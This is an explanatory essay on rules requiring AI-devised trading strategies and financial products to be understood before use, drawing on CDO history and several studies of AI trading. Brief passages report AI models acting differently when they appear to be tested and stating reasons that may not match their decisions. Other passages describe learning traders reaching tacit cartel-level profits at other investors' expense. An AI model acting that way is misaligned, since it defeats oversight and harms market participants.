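# Requiring AI-made trading strategies and financial products to be understood before they are used

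## What a rule requiring understandable strategies would ask

In the early decades of computerised trading, people wrote the rules that programs followed to decide what to buy and sell. Those systems had few parameters and were generally easy to interpret, according to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) in *Intelligent financial system*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. With machine learning, a computer derives its own decision rule from data, and the people who use the rule may be unable to explain it. Artificial intelligence (AI) of this kind can now devise trading strategies and design financial products, which are contracts that firms sell to other people. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the lack of explanation makes it hard for regulators to spot market manipulation or a threat to financial stability in time.

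One possible rule would bar any AI-made strategy from trading, and any AI-made financial product from going on sale, until someone accountable for it had shown that it was legible. A strategy or product is legible when a named overseer can correctly say what it will do, and why, in the situations that matter. The overseer is whoever has to judge it, which may be the firm's own compliance and risk staff, an exchange, or a public regulator. Several rules that spread after the 2008 financial crisis already require parts of this.

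### Strategies and products

A trading strategy is a rule, written or learned, for deciding what to buy and sell, when and how much. The firm that owns the strategy normally keeps it secret, and it affects others only through the orders it sends to the market. A financial product, or instrument, is a contract that a firm can sell to others, such as a note, a fund share or a futures contract. Its core is a payoff formula, which sets what the holder receives based on market prices. Regulators treat the two separately. Product rules cover the contract, the paperwork and the customer, while strategy rules cover software, testing and orders.

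Two invented examples, a note and a trading strategy, show the difference. The note is a structured product, an investment whose return depends on a formula containing one or more derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else). It runs for five years and pays 9% a year on three shares, whose weights a trained model resets every month. If any of the three ever closes below 60% of its starting price, the holder bears that share's loss at the end. The strategy is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. It trades stock-index futures every few seconds, and its owner retrains it every weekend.

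The note also shows that the categories can overlap. The contract is a product, but the model that resets the weights is in effect a strategy. Someone who checked only the contract's wording would miss the part that changes.

### How repackaging hid risk before 2008

The collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is the usual precedent for a financial invention that its overseers failed to keep up with. A bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, known as tranches, which are ranked by priority of payment. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and holders of the senior tranche lose money only once the junior tranche has nothing left.

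Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds survive, and the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The total expected loss is still 20 cents, but 19 cents of it now fall on the junior claim and one on the senior.

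Junior claims are hard to sell, so banks pool and split them again. Suppose a bank combines the junior claims from two separate pools and splits the result. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). It looks safer than one of the original bonds, even though it is built entirely from the claims that lose money first. Bankers called a CDO made from pieces of other CDOs a "CDO-squared".

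All of this depends on the defaults being independent. If the two bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and the split protects nobody. Even a default correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's chance of failure from 1% to 2.8%. The correlation isn't in the contract, so someone has to estimate it, and for American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) there was little history to estimate it from.

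Repackaging magnifies any error in the estimates. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and built a CDO-squared from the middle tranches of the 40 pools. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared earned the highest rating, triple-A. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 7.5%, the bonds' own rating barely changed, but the triple-A tranche fell to the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO, packaged only once, kept its triple-A rating in the 7.5% case.

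Banks applied this technique to mortgages on a very large scale. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), describes CDOs that bought low-rated tranches of mortgage securities and issued mostly triple-A tranches against them. In theory, sound loans in one region would offset losses in another, but when house prices fell, borrowers in many regions defaulted together. Ignorance of the risks was only one cause. The FCIC found that some participants had seen the dangers all along, and the firms that built, rated and insured CDOs earned fees on the volume sold. A rule requiring firms to understand CDOs before using them would have addressed the ignorance but not the incentive to sell more.

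A diligent buyer could not always have closed the gap by reading. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) said that the source and location of the underlying claims had become "anyone's guess". In a passage reprinted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he estimated that a buyer would have had to read about 200 pages for an ordinary mortgage-backed security and more than a billion for a CDO-squared.

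### Harari's warning

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has applied this worry to AI. In November 2023 he told The Guardian that AI could create devices "orders of magnitude more complex than CDOs", and he blamed the 2007–08 crisis on instruments that few people understood and that regulators therefore controlled badly. In an interview that Edwards (2024) conducted for the International Monetary Fund, he warned of AI-devised instruments that "no human being is capable of understanding, let alone regulating". In a May 2024 talk, which The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) reported, he guessed that perhaps 1% of people understand how the financial system works and asked what would happen to democratic accountability if the figure fell to zero.

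In these remarks Harari describes a possibility and names no such device. His account of 2008 also overstates the role of complexity. Understanding the two-bond CDO takes only school arithmetic, and the error was in an assumption about how borrowers would behave. An overseer can therefore fail by leaving the assumption behind a simple formula unchecked, as well as by being unable to follow a complicated one. Harari does not propose a rule that products must be understood before they are used. He told The Guardian that the main effort should go into institutions that can react quickly, because nobody can predict all the dangers and legislate against them in advance.

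### A test of understanding

Anyone drafting a legibility rule would need to define understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) offers a definition. Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, wrote the paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City organises for central bankers and economists. He thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks, and presents the paper as preparation for a bad case.

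On his definition, nobody understands a thing in general. A person understands it relative to a question, and the question has to specify the quantity of interest, the changes in circumstances under which the answer must still hold, and how much error is tolerable. The person understands if a deeper correct account would leave the answer the same. In symbols, let M be the person's picture of the thing, and let a(M, i) be the answer that M yields after an intervention i. M amounts to understanding if

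‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ of M and every intervention i that the question covers, where ε is the tolerance.

The CDO models may have given tolerable estimates of how often a tranche would default while house prices kept rising. They fail this test for a national fall in prices, because a more accurate account of how mortgages default together would have overturned the result. For the example note, the contract alone is enough to establish that a single close below 60% puts the holder's capital at risk, but not how the model will weight the three shares in a month when all of them are falling.

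Brunnermeier points out that no amount of checking can conclusively verify a claim to understanding, although a refinement can refute one. This is awkward for any rule that requires a certificate, because an overseer who signs off a strategy is reporting only that nobody has yet found a refinement that overturns the answer.

Brunnermeier's central worry is what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one party can reliably anticipate the other's responses while the other, using the best picture available to it, systematically misreads the first. This differs from asymmetric information, a familiar problem in finance, in which one side knows facts that the other lacks. Two traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates, but each knows what the other means by a rise, and disclosure or monitoring can narrow the gap. Understanding can become asymmetric with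 AI because models learn from an enormous written record of how people think, and people have no comparable record of how the models think. An unexplainable model creates this asymmetry only if it can also reliably anticipate the other party. An erratic black box can't do that, and there is no asymmetry between two AI traders when neither can predict the other.

His illustration comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake. The move contributed significantly to AlphaGo's win, and the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out its logic. The example fits the definition a little loosely, since the move demonstrated a better grasp of the board than of Lee's likely replies. It does show that a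 gap in understanding can close, but the commentators understood the move only after it had affected the game, and the rule would require understanding before use. Explanations are also harder to check in a market, which lacks Go's fixed rules and final score.

The history of aspirin suggests that an overseer sometimes doesn't need to know the mechanism. Manufacturers began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors judged it by clinical observation and statistics. Scientists explained how it works in 1971, but the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. By Brunnermeier's definition, society already understood aspirin for the questions that mattered, because the explanation did not change the answers. A rule requiring the mechanism to be known before the drug was used would have kept it from patients for about seventy years.

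Brunnermeier argues that people could safely rely on aspirin's results because a drug has three properties that an adaptive AI agent lacks. It is stable, so trial results stay valid. It is non-strategic, meaning it cannot fabricate evidence about itself. It is also bounded, because it acts through a single route that a finite set of trials can cover.

Some of these differences carry more weight than others. The example strategy plainly lacks stability, since the network that trades on Monday differs from the one that passed a test on Friday. The evidence for strategic behaviour is weaker. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which AI models behaved differently when cues suggested they were being tested, but he adds that the experimenters constructed the settings deliberately and that the results do not establish how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. A network that can only place futures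 orders also has fewer ways to fabricate evidence than an agent that writes reports. Some products lacked boundedness even before AI. Brunnermeier's examples include complex structured notes whose payoff depends on the path of prices.

A strategy can also pass tests of its results and later fail without adapting or deceiving anyone. Brunnermeier imagines a system trained on data from a decades-long fall in interest rates. Holding long-dated bonds pays well in such a period, so the system may learn just to hold them. Its record looks excellent until rates rise. An overseer who knew why the system made money would have a chance of anticipating the losses. Unlike with aspirin, knowing why it works could change the decision to use it.

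### Who has to understand

A rule could require the firm, the regulator or the buyer to understand an AI-made trading strategy or financial product. Each requirement calls for different knowledge, and a strategy or product might meet one but not another.

The firm is the easiest place to start because it holds the code, the data and the staff. It would need to know how much the strategy or product can lose, in what conditions, and when to stop it. Some banks did not know even this much before 2008. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS were among the banks that lost the most on CDOs, and the FCIC concluded that their top executives seemed not to have accepted how risky these products were, and may not have understood it. A senior manager's signature is not enough either, since a manager who cannot follow the strategy is, as Brunnermeier puts it, approving blindly.

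A regulator has to ask what happens when many strategies are used in one market, a question no single firm can answer. Brunnermeier expects the interaction of many AI traders to be harder to understand than any one of them. If he is right, a regulator could have a full explanation of every strategy and still not know how the market would respond to a shock.

Buyers matter to the rule only when there is a product to buy. They judge only their own purchase, so they have narrower questions about what it will pay them and what could make them lose money. A retail investor (a member of the public rather than a professional institution) could understand the 60% condition in the example note without knowing anything about neural networks. Whether understanding that condition is enough depends on how much the monthly weights can change what the investor receives.

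These people need not each understand everything. Brunnermeier allows for collective understanding, in which each member of a group understands part and relies on others for the rest. This reliance is justified if at least one member understands each part, and if institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. People in the CDO market relied on others without that justification. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the FCIC that he relied on the rating agencies. Michael Lamont, a former co-head for CDOs at Deutsche Bank, said it was not his job to judge whether the agencies' models rested on correct assumptions. Those models used incorrect correlation assumptions.

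The rules that spread after 2008 place the burden at different points in this chain. Product approval keeps a product off the market until an authority has examined and accepted it, and product intervention lets a regulator ban or restrict a type of product already on sale. Disclosure rules require the seller to describe how a product works. Suitability rules require sellers and advisers to recommend only products that fit the client, and makers may also have to define a target market, the group of buyers for whom they designed the product. For strategies, some authorities require firms to register their trading algorithms, and some require tests before use and again after a material change, meaning one that may alter how the algorithm behaves. Pre-trade controls are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market, whatever strategy produced it. Like Brunnermeier's proposal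 for separate human and AI trading venues, they do not depend on anyone understanding the strategy.

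## How AI produces trading strategies and financial products

How much of an AI-made strategy a person can read depends on the method that produced it. Some methods produce a formula or a page of code, and others produce a large table or network of numbers. A third kind produces no fixed rule and instead uses a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) to decide each trade as it comes up. Even when the rule is readable, an overseer has to work out why it makes money, how it will behave in new conditions and what will happen when other traders respond to it.

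### Searching for formulas and code

The oldest method is to generate many candidate rules and keep the ones that would have made money in the past. Researchers were already applying evolutionary search to trading rules in the 1990s, as *EvoQuantLab* (2026) recounts. A program varies and recombines simple rules, tests each on historical prices (a backtest) and builds the next batch from the ones that did best. Such systems could use only the building blocks their designers supplied. Language models are less limited because they can write whole programs. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the model turns a hypothesis in ordinary language into code, runs the code in isolation and backtests the result.

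*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search in detail. The researchers started with a simple bitcoin strategy that, every minute, forecasts the next price move, chooses how much bitcoin to hold and places a single order. Language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received the code of an existing version, its score and some of the better alternatives, and proposed a change. A simulator then scored the new version by its profit on 2024 prices, after deducting the estimated cost of its own orders moving the market. High-scoring versions became the starting points for further changes. The researchers locked the simulator and the accounting code so that no version could raise its score by altering the test. Each run took 8 to 19 hours and tried roughly 740 to 1,060 versions.

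The most ambitious run rewrote the forecast's inputs and the trading rules together. On prices from January to October 2025, which the search had not used, the new strategy made $724,000, compared with $47,000 for the original. Much of the increase came from trading about 15 times as much. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability and does not improve just because a strategy trades more, rose from 3.8 to 5.7. The results also suggest that the search overfitted to 2024. The 2025 profit was 39% of the 2024 profit, though the period was only about a quarter shorter, and the win rate fell from 69% to 50%. The simulator used prices pooled from several exchanges, and Kvasiuk and colleagues do not expect their figures to hold on a real exchange.

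Any search of this kind will find something that looks good. If N strategies are no better than chance and their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the best score will on average be up to √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, which is 3.7 for 1,000 strategies. Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that their search did better than luck because the 2025 profits of the successive best strategies rose more than tenfold during the run, whereas with luck alone they would have stayed flat. But one of those strategies lost money on the 2025 prices, so a firm that had stopped the search before it was replaced would have had a losing strategy despite its excellent record.

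The test itself can also be faulty. In *AutoScientist-Quant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a controller decides each round whether to improve a formula, combine several, change direction or stop. When they reviewed the evaluation code they had inherited from earlier work, they found and fixed two lookahead problems, where a backtest uses information from the future. An overseer who read every formula produced with that code could still have missed these faults.

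### A readable formula with an unknown reason

Kvasiuk and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve the same bitcoin strategy over 200 rounds. It raised the 2024 profit from $83,000 to $584,000, and the result earned $340,000 on the 2025 prices. One large jump came after the agent introduced what the paper calls a convex power-law sizing rule, which puts more money behind strong forecasts and less behind weak ones. The paper describes the rule in words. An invented version might read:

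position = $10,000 × z^1.7

Here z is the strength of the forecast relative to its usual size. When the forecast is for a fall, the strategy sells the same amount instead of buying it. A forecast of half the usual strength gives a position of about $3,100, one of usual strength gives $10,000, and one of double strength gives about $32,500. A rule that set the position in proportion to the forecast would give $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000.

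Anyone with a calculator can work out what this rule will do with a given forecast, but it is harder to tell why the rule makes money. Strong forecasts may be right often enough to justify putting extra money on them. Trades on weak forecasts may rarely earn enough to cover the fees, in which case the rule gains mainly by ignoring those forecasts. The simulator may charge too little for large orders, or the pooled prices may contain patterns that nobody could trade on, which Kvasiuk and colleagues suspect inflated their forecasting scores. It is also possible that the value 1.7 just happened to suit 2024.

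These explanations imply different results when conditions change. If fees fall, the rule loses much of its advantage under the second explanation but keeps it under the first. If large orders move real prices more than simulated ones, the biggest positions could be the ones that lose money. By Brunnermeier's definition, an overseer who has only the formula understands what position it will take, but not whether the rule will stay profitable if fees or market conditions change.

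The system that wrote the rule can also write a reason for it. MadEvolve writes a report in traders' language on each winning strategy, and Kvasiuk and colleagues found these reports valuable for telling a genuine idea from an accident of the data. But a plausible reason is easy to write once the backtest has picked the winner. Kvasiuk and colleagues also quote QuantEvolve's developers, who had not established whether that earlier system's hypotheses reflected market theory or were "post-hoc rationalizations for data-mined patterns".

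Successful searches also tend to produce longer rules. The most ambitious MadEvolve run expanded the forecast's inputs from 3 to 79. The researchers limited the number of adjustable constants, typically to between 15 and 20, because early runs without a limit fitted 2024 well but failed on later prices. Checking the parts separately would not have been enough either. In one experiment, the search produced a forecaster that was about twice as accurate on the 2025 prices by the standard measure, but when the researchers used it with the unchanged trading rules, the 2025 profit fell from $47,000 to $28,000. After they retuned eight trading settings to suit the new forecaster, the profit rose to $160,000.

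### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning nobody writes the rule, and neither does a language model. A program tries actions, receives a reward after each and shifts towards the actions that paid. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, use one of the simplest versions, Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, and each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from taking that action in that situation. After each trade it updates one cell:

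new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The forgetting rate α sets how much weight the latest trade gets, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Early on, the program mostly acts at random to fill in the table. Later, it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate.

In the study by Dou and colleagues, a situation consists of the last price (31 possible levels), the asset's last value (10 levels) and its current value (10 levels). That gives 3,100 situations, and with 15 possible order sizes for each, the table has 46,500 cells. The finished table is completely readable in the sense that anyone can look up what the trader will do in any situation, but each cell contains only a number, with no record of the experiences that produced it.

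Real markets have too many situations to list, so a neural network usually replaces the table. The invented example strategy, which trades stock-index futures every few seconds, uses such a network. Its owner can read its inputs, the reward used in training (say, profit after costs), the training code and a log of every order. But the trading rule is spread across the network's numbers, and available methods can explain such networks only partly.

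Retraining every weekend keeps the network up to date with recent prices, but the network can't learn from events that are missing from the data. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs from earlier ones in the details that matter. An overseer therefore has little data for testing what the example strategy would do in the next crisis.

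### Deciding case by case

A language-model agent can trade without a fixed strategy. The firm gives it instructions, market data and perhaps some tools, and asks for a decision. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) ran agents like this in a simulated market. The prompt contained a plain-language description of the market, an instruction to maximise total profit, a record of the last 30 periods and a note the agent had written to itself.

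An overseer can read all of that, including the agent's stated reason for each trade, so this looks like the easiest of the three methods to understand. Brunnermeier cautions that the stated reason is another output of the model and may not be a record of what produced the decision. Tran and Yu saw agents' writing differ from their decisions in a companion game about setting prices for goods, where most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

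It can also be difficult to repeat a decision to examine it. Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market with the same random seeds, so the agents in both copies should have given the same answers. Models on their own servers gave matching answers in 94–98% of calls. Models they reached through OpenAI's online service, which does not guarantee repeatable answers, did so in only 23–45%.

### What firms are using

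*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. The estimate covers every use of machine learning in trading, so it does not separate strategies that a machine devised from those that use a learned forecast inside a program that people wrote.

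Evidence from individual firms is more specific, though it doesn't show how much money depends on these systems. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe a BlackRock demonstration in which several language-model agents analyse company accounts, market sentiment and valuations to build a share portfolio. They also describe a forecasting system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that did about as well as expert human forecasters on a public test of prediction rather than trading. Dou and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, a 2024 report by US Senate committee staff found that hedge funds increasingly use AI to inform or determine their trades.

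### When learning traders meet

A firm can examine its own strategy in isolation, but the strategy's profit depends on who else is trading. Dou and colleagues tested what happens when two Q-learning traders share a market. Both observe the asset's true value in each period and trade alongside others who don't. If the two compete, each trades heavily on this information, which pushes the price towards the true value and reduces both traders' profits. They would trade less if they acted as a cartel, leaving the price further from the true value.

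The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and each session continued until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. The traders could not communicate and had no information about whom they were facing. Their average profits still settled between the competitive and cartel levels, regardless of how much random trading there was in the market. As profits rose, trading became more costly for everyone else and prices became less informative.

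Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. The first requires a market with little random trading and many investors who do not react to news about the asset's value. The price then shows whether anyone has traded heavily. When it moves sharply, both traders switch to heavy trading, which hurts both, and later they return to holding back. In effect, each punishes the other for trading heavily. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

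They call the second "artificial stupidity", and it results from how the table is updated. The following example uses the study's values of α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95, with invented estimates and profits. In some situation, heavy trading has an estimate of 100 and light trading 99.8. Heavy trading earns 5 on average, but random orders from other people can make the result a loss of 50 or a gain of 60. If the best estimate in the next situation is 100, a gain of 60 raises the estimate for heavy trading to 100.55. The program keeps trading heavily, and later results bring the estimate back down. A loss of 50 lowers it to 99.45, which is below the estimate for light trading, so the program switches and rarely returns to correct the mistake. Over millions of periods, both traders abandon heavy trading for this reason, and both earn more as a result.

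Tran and Yu devised a way to tell the two apart. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to trade more heavily for a single period, and compare the other trader's behavior with its behavior in the original. With a normal amount of random trading, their Q-learners had closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, yet the other trader did not react and the forced deviation was profitable. With little random trading, the other trader reacted weakly and the deviation was still profitable. Their market lacks investors who ignore news, whom Dou and colleagues found necessary for punishment, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

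The distinction affects what an overseer should do, because hiding information about recent trades might break up a cartel held together by punishment but would do little about two programs that have each learned to be timid. Either case would be hard to spot from inside one firm, where a trader that holds back looks prudent. Tran and Yu also found cartel-level profits with a one-line rule. In one market setting, a small language model trained against copies of itself learned to place an order equal to the asset value in its prompt, and it did the same when trading alone.

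Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is persuasive for the "artificial stupidity" cases, in which nobody is enforcing anything, but other investors still bear the cost. Dou and colleagues note that competition law mostly depends on evidence of communication or shared intent, so it might not cover an outcome that does the same harm without either.

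Language models seem less prone to collusion enforced by punishment, at least in these simulations. Only one of the nine prompted agents that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game punished a rival for cutting its price. Mixing different kinds of agents may also make collusion less likely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that, in a similar game, two language-model agents settled into sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but a language model paired with a Q-learner never did.

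Learning traders can also coordinate in ways that leave them worse off. Anand and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund that could fail if too many others withdrew. The Q-learners all withdrew even when the fund was sound. Withdrawing always paid a little, while staying in occasionally lost them everything, so each bad experience made staying look worse. A similar mechanism made the Q-learning traders timid, but here it hurts the investors, and Anand and colleagues call it "intrinsically different" from collusion. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's health was in the middle range, where either outcome was reasonable, identical models with identical instructions disagreed about what the others would do. Private, slightly inaccurate information about the fund's health made their decisions agree, but it had no effect on the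 Q-learners.

These results support Brunnermeier's view that explaining each trader separately is not enough. They don't show that trading algorithms collude in real markets, because they all come from small artificial markets, and the Q-learning sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

### Searching over payoff formulas

The systems described so far choose trades, place orders or make forecasts. None of them designed a contract for sale to investors, and Brunnermeier writes about AI-based financial products as a prospect that regulators should prepare for. But the search method would need little change to design products. A program could propose terms for a note, such as the shares it is linked to, the interest rate, the level that triggers a loss and the length of the contract. It could simulate thousands of paths for the share prices, calculate what the note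 would pay on each, score the result and vary the best candidates. The score might be the issuer's margin, which is the price buyers pay minus the estimated cost of delivering the payoff.

The example note could have come out of such a search. The 9% a year is the holder's compensation for bearing losses on the three shares. To make the invented terms exact, suppose that each share's loss counts in proportion to its weight in the final month. On a $1,000 investment the holder then gets back, apart from interest:

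$1,000 × (1 − the sum of weight × loss for every share that ever closed below 60%)

The earlier monthly weights affect only what the note would fetch if the holder sold it before the end.

A buyer can understand this formula and still not know how much the note is likely to lose, because that depends on how the model sets the weights. Suppose each of the three shares independently has a 20% chance of closing below 60% at some point, and that a share which does so ends the five years 50% down on average. With equal fixed weights, the expected loss is $100 (20% of 50% of $1,000). If the model always moves the whole weight onto a share that has crossed the line, the holder loses whenever at least one share crosses. This happens 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the expected loss is $244. If the model always moves the weight away from such shares, the holder loses only when all three cross, which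 happens 0.8% of the time, and the expected loss is $4.

A search scored on the issuer's margin would favour weights that drift towards the losing shares, even if nobody asked for that, because a note that pays back less costs less to provide. The search would also favour any note whose cost the pricing model underestimates. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe a similar danger for trading strategies, where a search fits itself to the assumptions of its simulator.

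## Approving financial products before they are sold

A regulator could block a note like this one before anyone bought it. Under product approval, the maker files the product's terms with the regulator, together with evidence about who will use it and what could go wrong. The regulator checks the filing against a published test and can approve the product, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Selling without approval is illegal. Because the maker has to show that the product passes the test, a product that nobody can assess stays off the market.

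Supporters of approval usually compare financial products to medicines, which US companies cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration has approved them. But a drug company can support its application with clinical trials. In *License to Deal*, a 2012 law article proposing approval for complex financial products, Saule Omarova concedes that experiments are generally not feasible in finance and that mathematical models are not fully reliable. Trial sales could only partly replace experiments because, in her view, even a single transaction could do lasting damage. Doctors who prescribed aspirin could see its effects, but a financial regulator has to decide before there are any results, so it depends more heavily on understanding the product.

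### Omarova's three tests

Omarova's proposal covers derivatives, structured products and securities backed by pools of loans. Institutions buy most of these, and she aims to protect the financial system more than the individual buyer. A bank that wanted to sell one would have to apply to a new agency, the Financial Product Approval Commission, and pass tests of economic purpose, institutional capacity and systemic effects.

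To show economic purpose, the bank would have to name the intended users and show that the product meets a business need that existing products do not. It would also have to show that this need significantly outweighs the product's likely use for speculation or avoiding regulation. A general claim about investors looking for yield would not be enough. Omarova's example is a swap that pays a hedge fund the return on a basket of shares. The bank would have to explain why the fund doesn't borrow money and buy the shares itself. She expects the real reason to be that the swap lets the fund borrow more or avoid a rule. She also suggests a presumption against approving products several layers removed from the original assets, such as the CDO-squared.

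The institutional capacity test comes closest to a legibility rule. The bank would have to prove that it can understand, measure, monitor and manage the risks to itself, its customers and the market. The agency would look at the bank's capital, staff, risk systems, disciplinary record and conflicts of interest, so it could approve a product for one bank and refuse it to another. For the example note, the bank would presumably need someone who could say what the weighting model does when all three shares are falling. Omarova does not explain how the agency would check that understanding, which is much harder to inspect than capital or disciplinary records.

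Under the systemic effects test, the bank would have to show that the product does not make the financial system unacceptably fragile. Omarova applies the test to ABACUS 2007-AC1, a CDO that Goldman Sachs built so that the hedge fund Paulson & Co. could bet against subprime mortgages. Goldman later paid $550 million to settle SEC charges over what it had told investors. Omarova would have let the agency block the deal because of its possible effects on the housing market, even if the bets had come from builders protecting themselves against a fall in house prices. This power is very broad, and using it well would require forecasting how the whole market would respond.

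The agency would have 90 days to decide and could extend that up to three times by 90 days each, so a difficult case might take almost a year. It could ask for changes to the terms or allow sales to a limited group first. A council of independent experts and public representatives would take part in the review. Courts would not enforce unapproved contracts.

After approval, the bank would still have to report significant changes in who used the product and how. If it changed the payment terms, the underlying assets or the intended users, it would have to decide in writing whether the new version needed its own approval. Retraining a model can leave all of these unchanged, so the example note could keep its approval even as its weights began to follow a different pattern. Omarova adds in a footnote that a complex strategy combining several approved products might itself need approval. This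 is an unusual case of product approval applying to a trading strategy.

### A test of hedging against speculation

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, independently proposed a similar agency in the same year, when both were at the University of Chicago. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Weyl and Posner, 2012) proposes that the agency approve a product if people are likely to use it more for hedging than for speculation. Hedging reduces a risk someone already faces, as when a farmer fixes the price of a crop before the harvest. Speculation adds risk. If two people who dislike risk bet on a coin toss, their expected wealth stays the same, but both are worse off.

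To apply the test, the agency would identify the event that triggers the product's payment, then estimate how many people lose money when it happens and how much they would pay for protection against it, given the next-best alternative. It would then estimate the demand from speculators, who may disagree about the future, want to avoid a regulation or a tax, or hope to exploit other investors' rules of thumb, such as buying anything rated triple-A. If comparing the two gave no clear answer, the agency could also consider whether the product helps businesses raise money, encourages wasteful races to trade first, or produces useful information.

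One of Weyl and Posner's examples is a security linked to the national incomes of the G7 countries, proposed by the economist Robert Shiller. Shiller and Stefano Athanasoulis calculated that such securities could be worth roughly $400 to each American as insurance. The economist Alp Simsek added speculation to the calculation, assuming that investors disagreed about growth as much as professional forecasters did. He found a loss of thousands of dollars per person, and the harm from speculation still outweighed the insurance benefit when he assumed a tenth as much disagreement. Weyl and Posner nevertheless call this a close case, because the securities might help governments raise money and plan. Applying the test therefore required judgement even though economists had estimated both the benefit of insurance and the harm from speculation.

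They also say their agency would probably have refused share options when these were new. Yet they accept that options may now do more good than harm, partly because policymakers use option prices to gauge how volatile investors expect the market to be. Applying the test at the start would probably have blocked that benefit.

The test could settle some cases without anyone understanding how a product works. The example note loses money when shares fall, as do most investors' other holdings, so it adds to their risk and would probably fail however the model set the weights. The test is harder to apply when a model determines whether the product pays at all. For example, crop insurance might pay when a neural network classifies a satellite picture as showing a failed harvest. Farmers might well want it as a hedge, but the agency could not tell how much protection they were getting without knowing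 which failed harvests the network would miss.

### Objections to an approval agency

Critics doubted that regulators would know enough. The Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* supposes that the agency had existed in 1998, as subprime lending began to grow, and argues that it would have understood the risk no better than others did. Weyl and Posner reply that bodies such as the FDA and the Federal Reserve attract capable staff and can hire consultants, and that applicants would pay for much of the research. This only partly answers the objection, because even capable staff would have had the same short history of subprime losses to study. Omarova's presumption against repackaged products would have worked better here, because it could have stopped the CDO-squared without a forecast of house prices. But she thinks ordinary loan securitisation has a valid purpose,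 so her agency might well have approved the underlying mortgage securities.

The economist John Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for Financial Innovation*, agrees that some financial products need regulation or even a ban. But he argues that Weyl and Posner miss the dangerous ones completely, and he takes this as a reason to distrust their proposed structure. A test for speculation will overlook products that are dangerous for other reasons.

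Critics often complain that the FDA is slow to approve drugs, and its officials may get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Weyl and Posner expect this to be less of a problem in finance because financial losses are less vivid than birth defects. They also think delay would do less harm there, since people can already hedge most risks quite well. They cite futures on US house prices, which appeared in 2006. Their test would have favoured these contracts, but investors had taken only $612 million of positions about a year and a half later. However, one unpopular product is weak evidence for a claim about financial innovation in general.

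A long review would also let competitors copy an idea before its inventor could profit from it. Weyl and Posner think banks already have too much incentive to invent products, but if they turned out to be wrong, they would protect new products from copying for about a year. Omarova argues that her scheme would hold back only innovation with no wider economic benefit, which assumes that the agency could identify such innovation. All three accept that banks might move the business abroad and that other countries would eventually need similar rules.

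Regulatory capture occurs when an industry ends up controlling its regulator. Weyl and Posner think the theory of capture is exaggerated. They argue that, applied generally, it would justify abolishing every government agency, and that industries usually oppose new regulators. They are mainly responding to the fear that banks would use the agency approving products to keep out competitors. In US futures markets, the industry instead used its influence to remove the approval requirement.

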